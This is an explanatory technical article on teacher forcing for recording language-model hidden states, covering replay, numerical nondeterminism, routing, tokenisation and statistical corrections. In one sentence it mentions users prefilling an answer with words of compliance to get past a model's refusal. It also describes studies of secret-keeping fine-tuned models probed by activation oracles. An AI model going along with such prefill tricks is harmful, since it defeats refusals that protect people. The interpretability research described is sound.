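# Teacher forcing as a stand-in for a language model's own generations in the study of hidden states

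## What is teacher forcing, and why are hidden states recorded with it?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling routine picks one, appends it, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. If $c$ stands for the context (the system prompt, the user's question, anything else that comes before the answer) and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, then at step $t$ the model supplies the distribution

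$$p(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The tokens already chosen sit to the right of the bar, so each of them can affect all the later ones.

To compute that distribution, a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector for each token position, called a hidden state or activation. A 500-token response in a model with 36 layers yields 18,000 of these vectors.

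Researchers study these vectors because they can carry information that never appears in the text. They usually do so with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a hidden state. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to study when a reasoning model decides whether to call an external tool, such as a search function. Each probe multiplies a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ by a learned weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and converts the result into a probability, $\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x})$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A probability of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction that the model will call the tool. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position, and the best ones predicted the decision before the model had written any of its reasoning. Because a probe can show that the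 information is present but not that the model uses it, the researchers also altered the activations and found that the model's behaviour changed.

Teacher forcing gives a language model supplied text in place of tokens sampled from its own predictions. The term goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), who used it in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* for a training technique that replaces the network's own output with the correct output in later computations. To record hidden states, a researcher does no training, but joins a prompt to an existing response, runs the model once over the whole string, and saves the vectors. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the same procedure as a way of testing models, in which the query is concatenated with a given answer and a single forward pass produces predictions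 for all the answer tokens.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and the supplied answer is "The capital is Sydney." After "is", the model may put nearly all of its probability on "Canberra", but teacher forcing still makes "Sydney" the next token. The model then computes hidden states for "Sydney" and the full stop in a context that contains an error it would probably not have made.

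A prefill applies teacher forcing to only the first part of the model's turn. Someone writes the opening, and the model continues from there. Users of Anthropic's Claude models can do this, as Lindsey explains in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), and some do it to get past a refusal by starting the answer with words of compliance. After the supplied words, the model generates normally, though from a starting point it may never have reached by itself.

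### Replay, changed context and external responses

Papers use "teacher forcing" or "a forward pass over the response" to describe situations that share little besides the code used to run them.

In a replay, the model first generates a response as usual, and the researcher then feeds exactly those tokens back in exactly the same context. Esakkiraja and colleagues generated reasoning traces with vLLM, a serving engine built for speed, saved the text and the positions of a few landmark tokens, and then recovered the hidden states in one full pass over prompt and continuation. They justify this step by causal attention, which prevents any position from drawing on later ones, so later tokens cannot affect earlier states. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, used a similar generate-then-extract protocol for more than 25,000 chain-of-thought traces from two Llama models. The text in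 a replay is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the model's own output distribution in the context under study, and the second pass repeats the original computation, subject to some numerical conditions.

The second pass can also place the model's own tokens after a different context. Some experiments do this by design and others by accident, for instance when a researcher generates responses under a long system prompt and leaves the prompt out when recording. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) deliberately had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer under one persona, such as a pirate, and then read the answer under another. In a further experiment, they asked the model to describe haggis, cut its reply to the opening words "Haggis is", and placed those words after a vaguer request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. In both experiments the model wrote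 the tokens but might have chosen others in the new context, which is why Asvin G. and Lindsey class the transplanted haggis opening as off-policy. A text the model wrote is therefore on-policy only if it is a sample from the model's distribution given the context in which it is read.

An external response comes from a person, another model or an editor. Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested this case. They had the same Llama model read its own answers to twenty prompts and those of four other models, including Qwen and Gemma, and measured the entropy of its next-token distribution. Entropy is the average surprise the model expects from its own distribution, where surprise is the negative log-probability, in nats, that the model gave to the token that came next. When the other model is closed, nobody outside the company can see its activations, so reading its text with an open model may be the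 only way to get any hidden states. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of methods for detecting hallucinations, call the open model in such a setup an inspector. They ask researchers to report its use explicitly, because its states replace the internal signal of the model that wrote the text and are not equivalent to it.

A methods section can easily omit these differences. A researcher who reports "activations over the assistant's response" may have replayed the model's own answer, dropped the system prompt, or fed in a dataset from 2023, and the resulting array has the same shape in each case.

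### Why researchers force text

The most obvious reason to record hidden states with teacher forcing is speed. Generating 500 tokens takes 500 runs in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it. When the whole text is known in advance, the hardware can process all positions at once. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) uses this in training. Its method has a model produce short stretches of reasoning as it reads a text and feeds them back into the model, which would normally force the computation to run step by step. Because the target reasoning is available beforehand, one parallel pass is enough. Recording activations is faster for the same reason. The full time saving applies only to external responses, because the text for a replay must first be generated. A fast engine can do that, leaving only the recording to a slower, instrumented pass.

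Teacher forcing is also useful because activations are rarely stored with transcripts. In the 36-layer model from earlier, with vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, the hidden states of one 500-token response fill about 147 megabytes, while the text fills a few kilobytes. A company that wants to examine the hidden states from last month's conversations will therefore have to run the model over the text again. If it kept the full context and the same version of the model, it can do a replay. If the log holds only the visible messages, without the system prompt or the hidden reasoning, the new run has a changed context.

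Teacher forcing also lets researchers reuse existing labels. RAGTruth, one of the benchmarks Belikova and Rykov survey, consists of model-written answers in which annotators have marked the spans that conflict with the source document or have no basis in it, and noted whether each fault is evident or subtle. A researcher training a probe for unsupported claims can feed these answers to any open model and have labelled hidden states the same day. To use the model's own responses instead, she would have to generate new answers and pay for new annotation for each model.

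Some behaviour is also too rare to collect easily from a model's own generations. If a model makes a certain kind of mistake once in a thousand answers, collecting a hundred examples requires generating about a hundred thousand answers and finding the mistakes among them. Writing the mistakes into the text takes far less work. FAVA-Bench inserts controlled factual errors into text, and HADES alters existing passages. The same method works for lies, insults or dangerous advice, which a well-behaved model seldom produces on request.

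How errors got into a dataset affects what a detector can learn from it, and Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by this origin, which they call provenance. Natural data, such as RAGTruth, consists of outputs that models produced while doing the intended task, in which annotators later found the hallucinations. Semi-natural data also contains models' own errors, but researchers set up conditions that make errors likely. PsiloQA withholds the passage needed to answer the question, and HaluEval-Wild selects real user queries that tend to cause errors. Such datasets overrepresent the kinds of error that these conditions provoke. Synthetic data, such as FAVA-Bench and HADES, contains errors that the builders created directly, so they can choose how many of each kind to include. Belikova and Rykov warn that synthetic data may carry traces of its construction, and that good performance on it does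 not necessarily transfer to naturally occurring errors. This is a general point about benchmarks, and their own experiment concerns the scoring of marked spans, so the warning is a reason to test for transfer but doesn't show how often it fails.

How an error arose is a separate question from which model wrote the text. An answer in RAGTruth is natural with respect to the model that wrote it. If it is fed to a different model, it is an external response, and the hidden states come from a model reading another model's natural error. Conversely, if researchers withhold a passage from the model under study, let it guess, and replay the guess, the error is semi-natural but the text is fully on-policy in that context. An edited answer counts as external from the edit onwards, even if the model under study wrote the original.

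### Holding the words still

Cost, labels and rarity are reasons of convenience, and a researcher with enough money could do without teacher forcing in each case. The remaining reason is experimental design. Hidden states depend heavily on the words the model is processing. If a model writes different sentences under two conditions, the difference in wording alone will make its states differ, and any other effect of the conditions will be hard to see. Teacher forcing removes this difference by using the same words in both conditions.

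The clearest example is an experiment in Lindsey's paper on introspection. The prompt tells the model to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In the control condition, the prompt tells it *not* to think about aquariums. The written sentence is the same in both conditions. To test whether the instruction affects the hidden states, Lindsey derived a concept vector for "aquariums" from the model's activations when it is about to talk about them. He then computed the vector's cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with the hidden states over the response tokens. Vectors for unrelated words served as a baseline.

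In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, the concept was strongly present under "think" and only slightly above zero under "don't think". Its strength varied between sentences and tended to spike on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. All the Claude models in the comparison had a gap in the same direction. The word "aquariums" appears in both prompts, so its presence alone cannot explain the gap. The gap became much smaller or vanished when Lindsey mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase that gave no order, such as "I don't often think about" it. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction.

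The model in this experiment copies the sentence because the prompt tells it to. With open models, a researcher can skip generation and use teacher forcing to place the sentence in the model's turn. Little should change, because the forced text is almost exactly what the model would have written. This makes the design unusually safe for teacher forcing, but Lindsey concedes that the representation might be a by-product of a readiness to write about aquariums, even though the prompt makes clear that the model shouldn't.

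Researchers can also hold the words constant and change the model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then asked an activation oracle to name it. An activation oracle is a second language model that takes hidden states as input and answers questions about them in plain language. When copies that had learned to give clues gave one in their own words, the oracle named the secret exactly in 93% of cases. But the oracle might simply have picked up the meaning of the clue. So in another condition Bersia and Gaintseva ran fixed, neutral replies through the copies in one forced pass, with no sampling. Recovery from the clue-giving copies remained strong, even though the words of the reply could no longer reveal the secret.

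However, none of the copies chose those neutral replies. The result concerns what a copy's states contain while it processes a neutral sentence it did not write. Extending the result to neutral sentences the copy would write unprompted requires another argument or experiment. Most studies that use external responses have the same limitation, and in many it is more serious because the forced text is a lie or a blunder that the model was unlikely to produce.

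Teacher-forced text and generated text differ in where their context comes from, which is one reason to be careful about substituting one for the other. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) notes that a model computes the states of a prompt under a fixed context from outside, and the states of its own output under a context that it increasingly produces itself. It also reports that averaging states over prompt tokens does not give the structure that averaging over generated tokens does. A prompt is not a forced response, so this result does not settle whether forced text in the model's own turn can stand in for generated text, but it does show that hidden states are not all interchangeable.

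A model computes hidden states $h(c, r)$ when it reads a supplied response $r$ after context $c$, and $h(c, y)$ when it generates its own response $y$ in the same context. The researcher has measured the first and wants to draw conclusions about the second. Whether the measurements support those conclusions depends largely on the kind of claim. Who wrote a passage matters little to the claim that a certain layer encodes its topic, but it matters a great deal to the claim that the model intended to deceive, because a model may read a lie without having had any inclination to tell it.

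## When are the recorded states identical to those of generation?

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state at a position depends only on the model's weights and the tokens up to and including that position. Replaying a generated text through the same model changes neither, so in exact arithmetic it reproduces every state that the model computed during generation. If the replayed states differ from the originals, at least one of these conditions was not met.

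### The argument, layer by layer

Number all the tokens, context and answer together, as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and write $h_i^\ell$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The bottom state $h_i^0$ is the embedding, a vector that the model looks up for token $x_i$ and in some models adjusts for its position. Each layer then has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position by itself. For the attention step, learned matrices turn each state into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The result at position $i$ is a weighted average of values,

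$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Both sums stop at position $i$ because of the causal mask. In practice the software sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

It follows by induction over layers that the state at every position depends only on the weights and on the tokens up to that position. This holds at layer 0, because an embedding depends only on its own token. If it holds at layer $\ell$, it also holds at layer $\ell+1$, because that layer computes $h_i^{\ell+1}$ from $h_1^\ell, \dots, h_i^\ell$, none of which depends on a token after $i$.

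During generation, the engine stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache and computes only the newest position. It can reuse the stored values because, as in the proof, a new token cannot alter the keys and values before it. A replay uses the same formulas but computes the states at all positions together instead of one at a time.

This argument does not depend on the sampler, which affects later hidden states only through the tokens it chooses. Temperature, probability cut-offs and the random seed act on the distribution that comes out of the last layer, and they determine only the next token. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) identifies the only two channels between positions in an ordinary transformer. Attention passes information from a position to the next layer at that position and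 later ones. The chosen token passes information from the last layer back to the first, and it can carry at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits, about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000.

A transformer's states therefore cannot depend on who chose a token. If the model in the Australian example had sampled "Sydney" itself, its states at "Sydney" and at the full stop would be the same as in the forced pass. These states may well reflect that the word was improbable, since later positions can attend to the state at "is", where the model favoured "Canberra", but they would do so equally in both cases. The states recorded on an external response are thus the ones the model would have had if it had drawn exactly those tokens. Doubts about such recordings concern how likely the model was to draw those tokens, and how its states on improbable text compare with those on its usual output.

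### A worked example

Suppose a model has one layer and one attention head, every vector is a single number ($d = 1$), and the query, key and value all equal the input. For the inputs 1 and 2, the scores at position 2 are $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $2 \times 2 = 4$. Their exponentials are 7.389 and 54.598, which give weights of 0.119 and 0.881, so the output is $0.119 \times 1 + 0.881 \times 2 = 1.881$.

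If we append a third token with input 0, the mask keeps it out of the sum at position 2, so the output there remains 1.881. Without a mask, the new token would receive a small share of the weight and lower the output to 1.851. At position 3 the query is 0, so all three scores are 0 and the output is 1.0, the plain average of 1, 2 and 0.

| Inputs | Output at position 1 | Output at position 2 | Output at position 3 |
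|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1.881 | none |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1.0 | 1.881 | 1.0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.667 |

In the last row, an editor has replaced the model's 2 with a 1. The output at position 2 falls to 1.0, and the output at position 3 falls from 1.0 to 0.667, although its token is still 0. The output at position 1 stays the same because it comes before the edit. Editing one word can therefore change the states at every later word.

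### Which state chose the token?

The model draws token $t$ from a distribution it computed at position $t-1$. It computes the state at position $t$ one step later, with the chosen token as input. Someone who examines the state at a word to learn why the model wrote it is therefore looking at the model after the choice.

With external text, this mistake can produce a spurious result. The state before a forced lie depends only on the preceding text, whereas the state at the lie also depends on the false word itself. A probe trained on states at the lie may only detect that word, in which case its accuracy would not measure an inclination to lie.

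Anderson's generate-then-extract protocol shows the bookkeeping in a replay. Each Llama model first wrote up to 512 tokens by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Anderson then ran a forced pass over the $P$ prompt tokens and $T$ generated tokens together and kept the final-layer state $H$ at each position. With positions counted from zero, the protocol defines

$$h_0 = H_{P-1}, \qquad h_t = H_{P-1+t} \quad (t = 1, \dots, T).$$

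The state $h_0$ is the one at the last prompt token, from which the model chose the first token of the answer. The state $h_t$ is the one at generated token $t$, which the model chose from $h_{t-1}$. A normal generation loop stops once it has drawn the final token and never runs the model on it, so the last state, $h_T$, exists only because of the second pass. It is the state the model would have computed had it continued. But Anderson also trained small networks to predict $h_T$ from $h_0$, and $h_T$ is not among the states that produced the answer.

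The same symbol can refer to different states in different papers. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), a study of hallucination, records states during generation and uses $h_t$ for the state that produced the token drawn at step $t$, whereas Anderson's $h_t$ comes after the corresponding token. Esakkiraja and colleagues use separate names for the state just before the first reasoning token and the state at that token.

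Software can also shift the index. Many serving engines store the cache for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026), which describes a tool that reads a coding model's hidden states to decide which text to discard, reports that its serving engine computed no states for the reused positions. The engine returned an array covering only the remaining tokens, with no warning, so row 300 belonged to a token well after the 300th.

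*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether generated code is correct, replays saved responses to get hidden states because vLLM does not expose them. The thesis discloses that its states come from replayed text. This practice is sound as long as the second pass uses the same weights, tokens and arithmetic as the first.

### Rounding and batch size

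Computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example in which adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ yields 0, while subtracting first yields 0.1. A language model adds up thousands of products for each number in a hidden state, and the order of addition depends on how the GPU divides the work.

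That division depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the engine processes together. Thinking Machines Lab found that a forward pass on an identical batch gives identical bits every time, but changing the batch size can change the result for a single request. The division also depends on how many of a text's tokens the engine processes at once. During generation it processes the 1,000th token alone, with 999 positions in the cache, whereas in a replay it processes all 1,000 together. Some attention programs process cached and new positions separately, in blocks of, say, 32. They need five blocks for 80 cached positions and 48 new ones, but only four for 128 new positions, so they add the numbers in a different order.

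A model can generate different texts from the same prompt even with greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 greedy completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman with Qwen3-235B and got 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

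However, these figures greatly overstate the problem for a replay. Texts diverge when two candidate tokens are nearly tied and a rounding error reverses their order, after which each run continues from its own token. A replay fixes the tokens, so the error cannot grow in this way, but the numerical difference on identical text remains. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs with the same preceding text gave the token "know" probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64% at the point where they diverged. That difference is not negligible, but the example is unlikely to be typical because it was meant to illustrate a reversal.

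*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compares generation with a cache to generation that recomputes the whole prefix at every step, on the same hardware. For three models in FP16, the two methods gave different text in every case within 128 tokens, even with greedy decoding. In FP32, they gave the same tokens. Chodavarapu and Xu conclude that cached generation in FP16 is fundamentally not equivalent to recomputation. Their experiment shows that the two methods round differently, but each method continued from its own tokens, so the later distance between them reflects both rounding and the change in text. The 100% rate is also surprisingly high, since Yuan and colleagues found FP16 steadier than BF16 over much longer answers.

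Reinforcement learning provides a better measurement because its software routinely replays generated text. A fast engine generates the answers, and a separate training engine recomputes the probability of each token. The two can be compared by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two distributions, which is zero when they are the same. Thinking Machines Lab reports a divergence of around 0.001, with occasional spikes, in a run that corrected for the mismatch between the engines. After the Lab made sampling and training bitwise identical, the divergence stayed at exactly zero. The identity argument therefore holds on real hardware when the arithmetic matches.

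A difference of this size should rarely matter to a probe that separates its two classes by a wide margin. It could matter in a study of very small differences between conditions, especially if one condition uses states saved during generation and the other uses replayed ones. Recording the states in the same way for both conditions avoids that confound. Some engines offer a deterministic mode for exact agreement. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, the group behind the SGLang engine, reports that fifty trials gave a single output in this mode and up to 18 different ones without it. The type of GPU can still matter. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that programs whose results do not depend on batch size are still tied to one GPU architecture, and it restricts its own programs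 to standardised operations to get the same bits on different architectures.

### Experts that change between engines

Rounding matters more in a mixture-of-experts model. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores a set of small networks, called experts, and sends the token through only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those chosen, a tiny rounding difference can swap one for the other and abruptly change the layer's output.

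Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing differs between generation and replay. They generated about 20 million response tokens by running Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, then passed the same sequences through the training engine Megatron. In the replay, about 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

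The effect on the output was much smaller than these percentages suggest, probably because swaps happen at the cut-off, where the selected expert has the least weight. The divergence between the engines was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts). However, tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the engines were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in Qwen3-8B. Ma and colleagues compared probabilities and expert choices, so we can't tell from their figures how far the hidden states moved.

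Their remedy, rollout routing replay, saves the experts chosen during generation and reuses them on the second pass. This reduced the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same technique as the most important change for stable reinforcement learning in its model, which uses only one expert per token. The case for saving the routing is stronger in such a model because a different choice of expert replaces the whole expert contribution. Both groups used the technique to stabilize training, but a researcher recording activations could also use it to bring the second pass closer to generation.

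### When the tokens or the context change

A more basic failure than rounding is to replay different tokens from those the model processed. Many pipelines save the text and discard the token IDs, but the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, "The" is a single token, but the model can also write it as "T" followed by "he". If it does, the tokeniser will return the single token when it re-encodes the saved text. From that point on, the states may differ and every saved index is off by one.

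Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded answers from four models. This changed up to 5.2% of the answers but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. They also deliberately split one token per answer, about one in 25, while training a small model on three-digit addition. This moved a training update 0.556 times as far as using an entirely different batch of answers did, and splitting the earliest possible token moved it 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. These figures measure changes in weight updates, not distances between hidden states, and the splits were far more frequent than the changes re-encoding causes. For most studies, retokenisation will affect a few answers badly and the rest not at all, and saving the token IDs avoids the problem.

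In conversations with an AI agent, the prompt can also differ from the tokens the model generated earlier. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a setup in which the client resubmits the conversation as structured data at every turn, and the server builds a new prompt from it. The chat template, which arranges messages into the model's input format, leaves out the model's earlier reasoning and writes earlier tool calls in a different form. If the model put a control marker in the wrong place, the marker can come back as ordinary characters instead of a single reserved token. Passing the original token IDs back to the model would avoid this conversion.

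Leaving old reasoning out of later prompts is often intended. The model writes its first answer with its first round of reasoning in context, but when it writes its second answer, it processes the first again without that reasoning. The first answer therefore has two sets of states, both from normal use, and no single pass over the conversation can reproduce the states behind both answers. A faithful replay needs a separate pass for each turn, with the prompt that the server actually built for it.

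A missing system prompt has the same effect on the whole response. In the worked example, if the initial 1 stands for the system prompt, removing it leaves 2 and 0. The output at the 2 rises from 1.881 to 2.0. The output at the 0 remains 1.0 by coincidence, so one matching state doesn't prove that the contexts matched. The identity argument doesn't limit the size of the change. A system prompt that sets the date may hardly affect the states in a recipe, while one that tells the model to conceal something could account for the feature a researcher hopes to find.

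### Steering and fed-back states

The weights and tokens can be identical and the replay still wrong if something else acted on the model during generation. Steering is the usual example. The researcher adds a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards some behaviour, as in

$$h_t^{(l)} \leftarrow h_t^{(l)} + \lambda v^{(l)},$$

where $l$ is the layer, $v^{(l)}$ is typically the average difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, measured the resulting shift in Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for political stance. In the version of the model that reasons in words, a strength of 1 moved the state by 1.24 standard deviations and a strength of 10 by 11.93. A replay without the vector leaves out this shift and everything that follows from it in later layers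 and positions, but keeps the words that steering produced. The result is an unsteered model processing a steered model's text. To reproduce the original states, the second pass must add the same vector at the same layer and positions with the same strength.

The argument fails for some newer models, because tokens are no longer the only thing fed back into the first layer. COCONUT, one of the methods that Huang and Qi study, feeds a hidden state back as the next input in place of a word. Their versions of it take five such steps, called continuous thoughts, before writing. The transcript does not record what happened in these steps, so the visible tokens no longer determine the states that follow.

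Tirosh and colleagues' LIFT architecture keeps the visible token but adds a second input, a vector built from the model's previous output distribution over its 1,024 most probable tokens. The model can process a prompt in one parallel pass, with a learned placeholder in place of these vectors. The same sentence can therefore have different states depending on whether the model receives it as a prompt or generates it, which is impossible in an ordinary transformer.

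Replay is still possible because neither method draws the fed-back vector at random. A researcher who knows the full context and where the feedback occurred can recover the vectors by running the model step by step, or can save them during generation. An ordinary parallel pass over the transcript does not recover them.

Even with a complete transcript, a parallel pass can produce different hidden states from those of generation. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a model with layers that update an internal memory as they process text. The model processes generated tokens one at a time with an exact update rule, but processes prompts in parallel with an approximation that improves with repeated refinement. On identical text, the approximation with two rounds of refinement gave lower perplexity, a measure of average surprise, than the exact rule for every model and length tested. The gap widened beyond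 the length used in training, and further rounds closed only part of it. To reproduce the states of generation in such a model, a researcher has to force the response's tokens through the exact rule one by one, which is slower than a single parallel pass.

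## How does external text differ from what the model would have written?

The function $h$, which turns a context and a response into hidden states, is the same for forced and generated text, so only the source of the responses differs. The model under study draws its own responses from a distribution $p(y \mid c)$, while external responses come from some other distribution $q(r \mid c)$. Let $f$ be a measurement on the states, such as a probe's output at a certain position. The researcher has the first of these averages and wants the second:

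$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\,[f(h(c,r))] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[f(h(c,y))].$$

Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. Apart from rounding, any systematic error in the average therefore comes from the difference between $p$ and $q$.

### Distance between two sources of text

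One way to measure that difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible responses:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y \mid c) - q(y \mid c)|.$$

The total variation $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$ is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when no response could come from both. If $f$ always lies between $a$ and $b$, its averages under $p$ and $q$ differ by at most $(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$. This follows from subtracting the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ from $f$. The difference between the averages stays the same because $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, and every value of $f$ is now within $(b-a)/2$ of zero. For a probe whose output runs from 0 to 1, a total variation of 0.1 limits the error in the mean score to 0.1.

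The Kullback–Leibler divergence is easier to work with over many tokens, because it splits into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim p}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The chain rule for divergence holds because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. So if the two sources differ by an average of 0.05 nats per token, their divergence over a 200-token response is 10 nats.

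Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, bounds total variation using KL divergence. If the KL divergence is 0.05 nats per token, the total variation is at most 0.32 after four tokens and 0.5 after ten. After forty tokens the bound reaches 1, which is uninformative because total variation can never exceed 1. Since the state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, the bound constrains states early in a response but not those from the fortieth token on.

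However, a measurement can still be accurate when the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound covers the worst case, a measurement that detects who wrote the text. A probe for topic might give the same average on text from two writers who hardly ever produce the same sentence.

The KL divergence depends on the order of $p$ and $q$. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains this asymmetry for a small student model that learns from a larger teacher. Averaging over the student's samples heavily penalises text that is improbable under the teacher, but puts little direct penalty on the student for omitting the kinds of text that only the teacher would write. Similarly, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ is large when an external writer uses wording that the model would avoid, and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is large when the model often writes things that the external writer wouldn't. For example,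 a dataset of one-line refusals could have a low $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$ but a very high $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$.

### Surprise and entropy

Researchers can rarely compute either divergence, but a forced pass gives them the surprisal of every token. Suppose that at each step the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The surprisal is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats when the first comes next and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.303$ nats when the second does. The entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by the model's probabilities, or $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$ nats.

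| How the text arises | Share of the likelier token | Mean surprise (nats) | Surprise minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model samples at temperature 1 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 0 |
| The model samples at temperature 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.132 | −0.193 |
| The model decodes greedily | 1.000 | 0.105 | −0.220 |
| An external writer picks each token half the time | 0.500 | 1.204 | +0.879 |

When a model samples at temperature 1, the expected surprise of the next token equals the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey use this to define a token's relative excess surprise, $(S-H)/H$, where $S$ is the token's surprise and $H$ is the entropy just before it. In the example, this is −0.68 for the common token and +6.08 for the rare one. The average is zero when the model samples from its own probabilities.

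Mean surprise on external text is the writer's own entropy plus $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$. For the writer in the last row, this is $0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204$. High surprise can therefore come partly from the writer's own entropy. A matching average also does not prove that the text is on-policy. A writer who used the rare token at exactly every tenth position would also average 0.325 nats, though the model would almost never produce such regular text.

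The greedy row shows that even a model's own text depends on the decoding settings. The model wrote every word, but the text is less surprising than a sample at temperature 1 and never includes the second token. If users get responses sampled at temperature 0.7, then $p$ must be the distribution at temperature 0.7, and greedy answers are a poor sample of it. In a real model the difference can also grow along the response, because each token changes the later probabilities. Asvin G. and Lindsey used the base version of Llama-3.1-70B to generate twenty continuations of web text at each temperature. As the text went on, the entropy stayed roughly flat at temperature 1, fell at lower temperatures, and rose at a high temperature.

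Averaging surprise over a response can hide a single unlikely word. If an editor swaps in a word to which the model gave a probability of 0.0001, the surprise at that word is 9.2 nats, but the average over 200 tokens rises by only about 0.05. Such spikes stand out most in chat, where models are often nearly certain of the next token. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 on web text. These texts differ in formatting and kind of writing as well as author, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to authorship.

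### Why reweighting rarely rescues a long response

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance sampling. Each external response gets a weight, the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the external source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[f(h(c,y))] = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\left[\frac{p(r \mid c)}{q(r \mid c)}\, f(h(c,r))\right].$$

External text can be corrected to match what the model would have written by weighting each response by the model's probability of producing it divided by the external writer's. A response that the writer produces half as often as the model would therefore gets a weight of two. The correction is exact as long as the writer could have produced every response that the model might. Greedy text fails this condition because greedy decoding produces only one response to each prompt, and weighting can't account for the responses it leaves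 out.

Importance sampling can require an impractical number of responses. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q))$ samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. Roughly, if the divergence is $L$ nats, the external source produces the model's typical responses about $e^{-L}$ times as often as the model does, so a researcher needs around $e^{L}$ draws to see one. At 10 nats, this is about 22,000 responses to a single prompt. At 20 nats, which the same two sources reach after 400 tokens, it is nearly 500 million.

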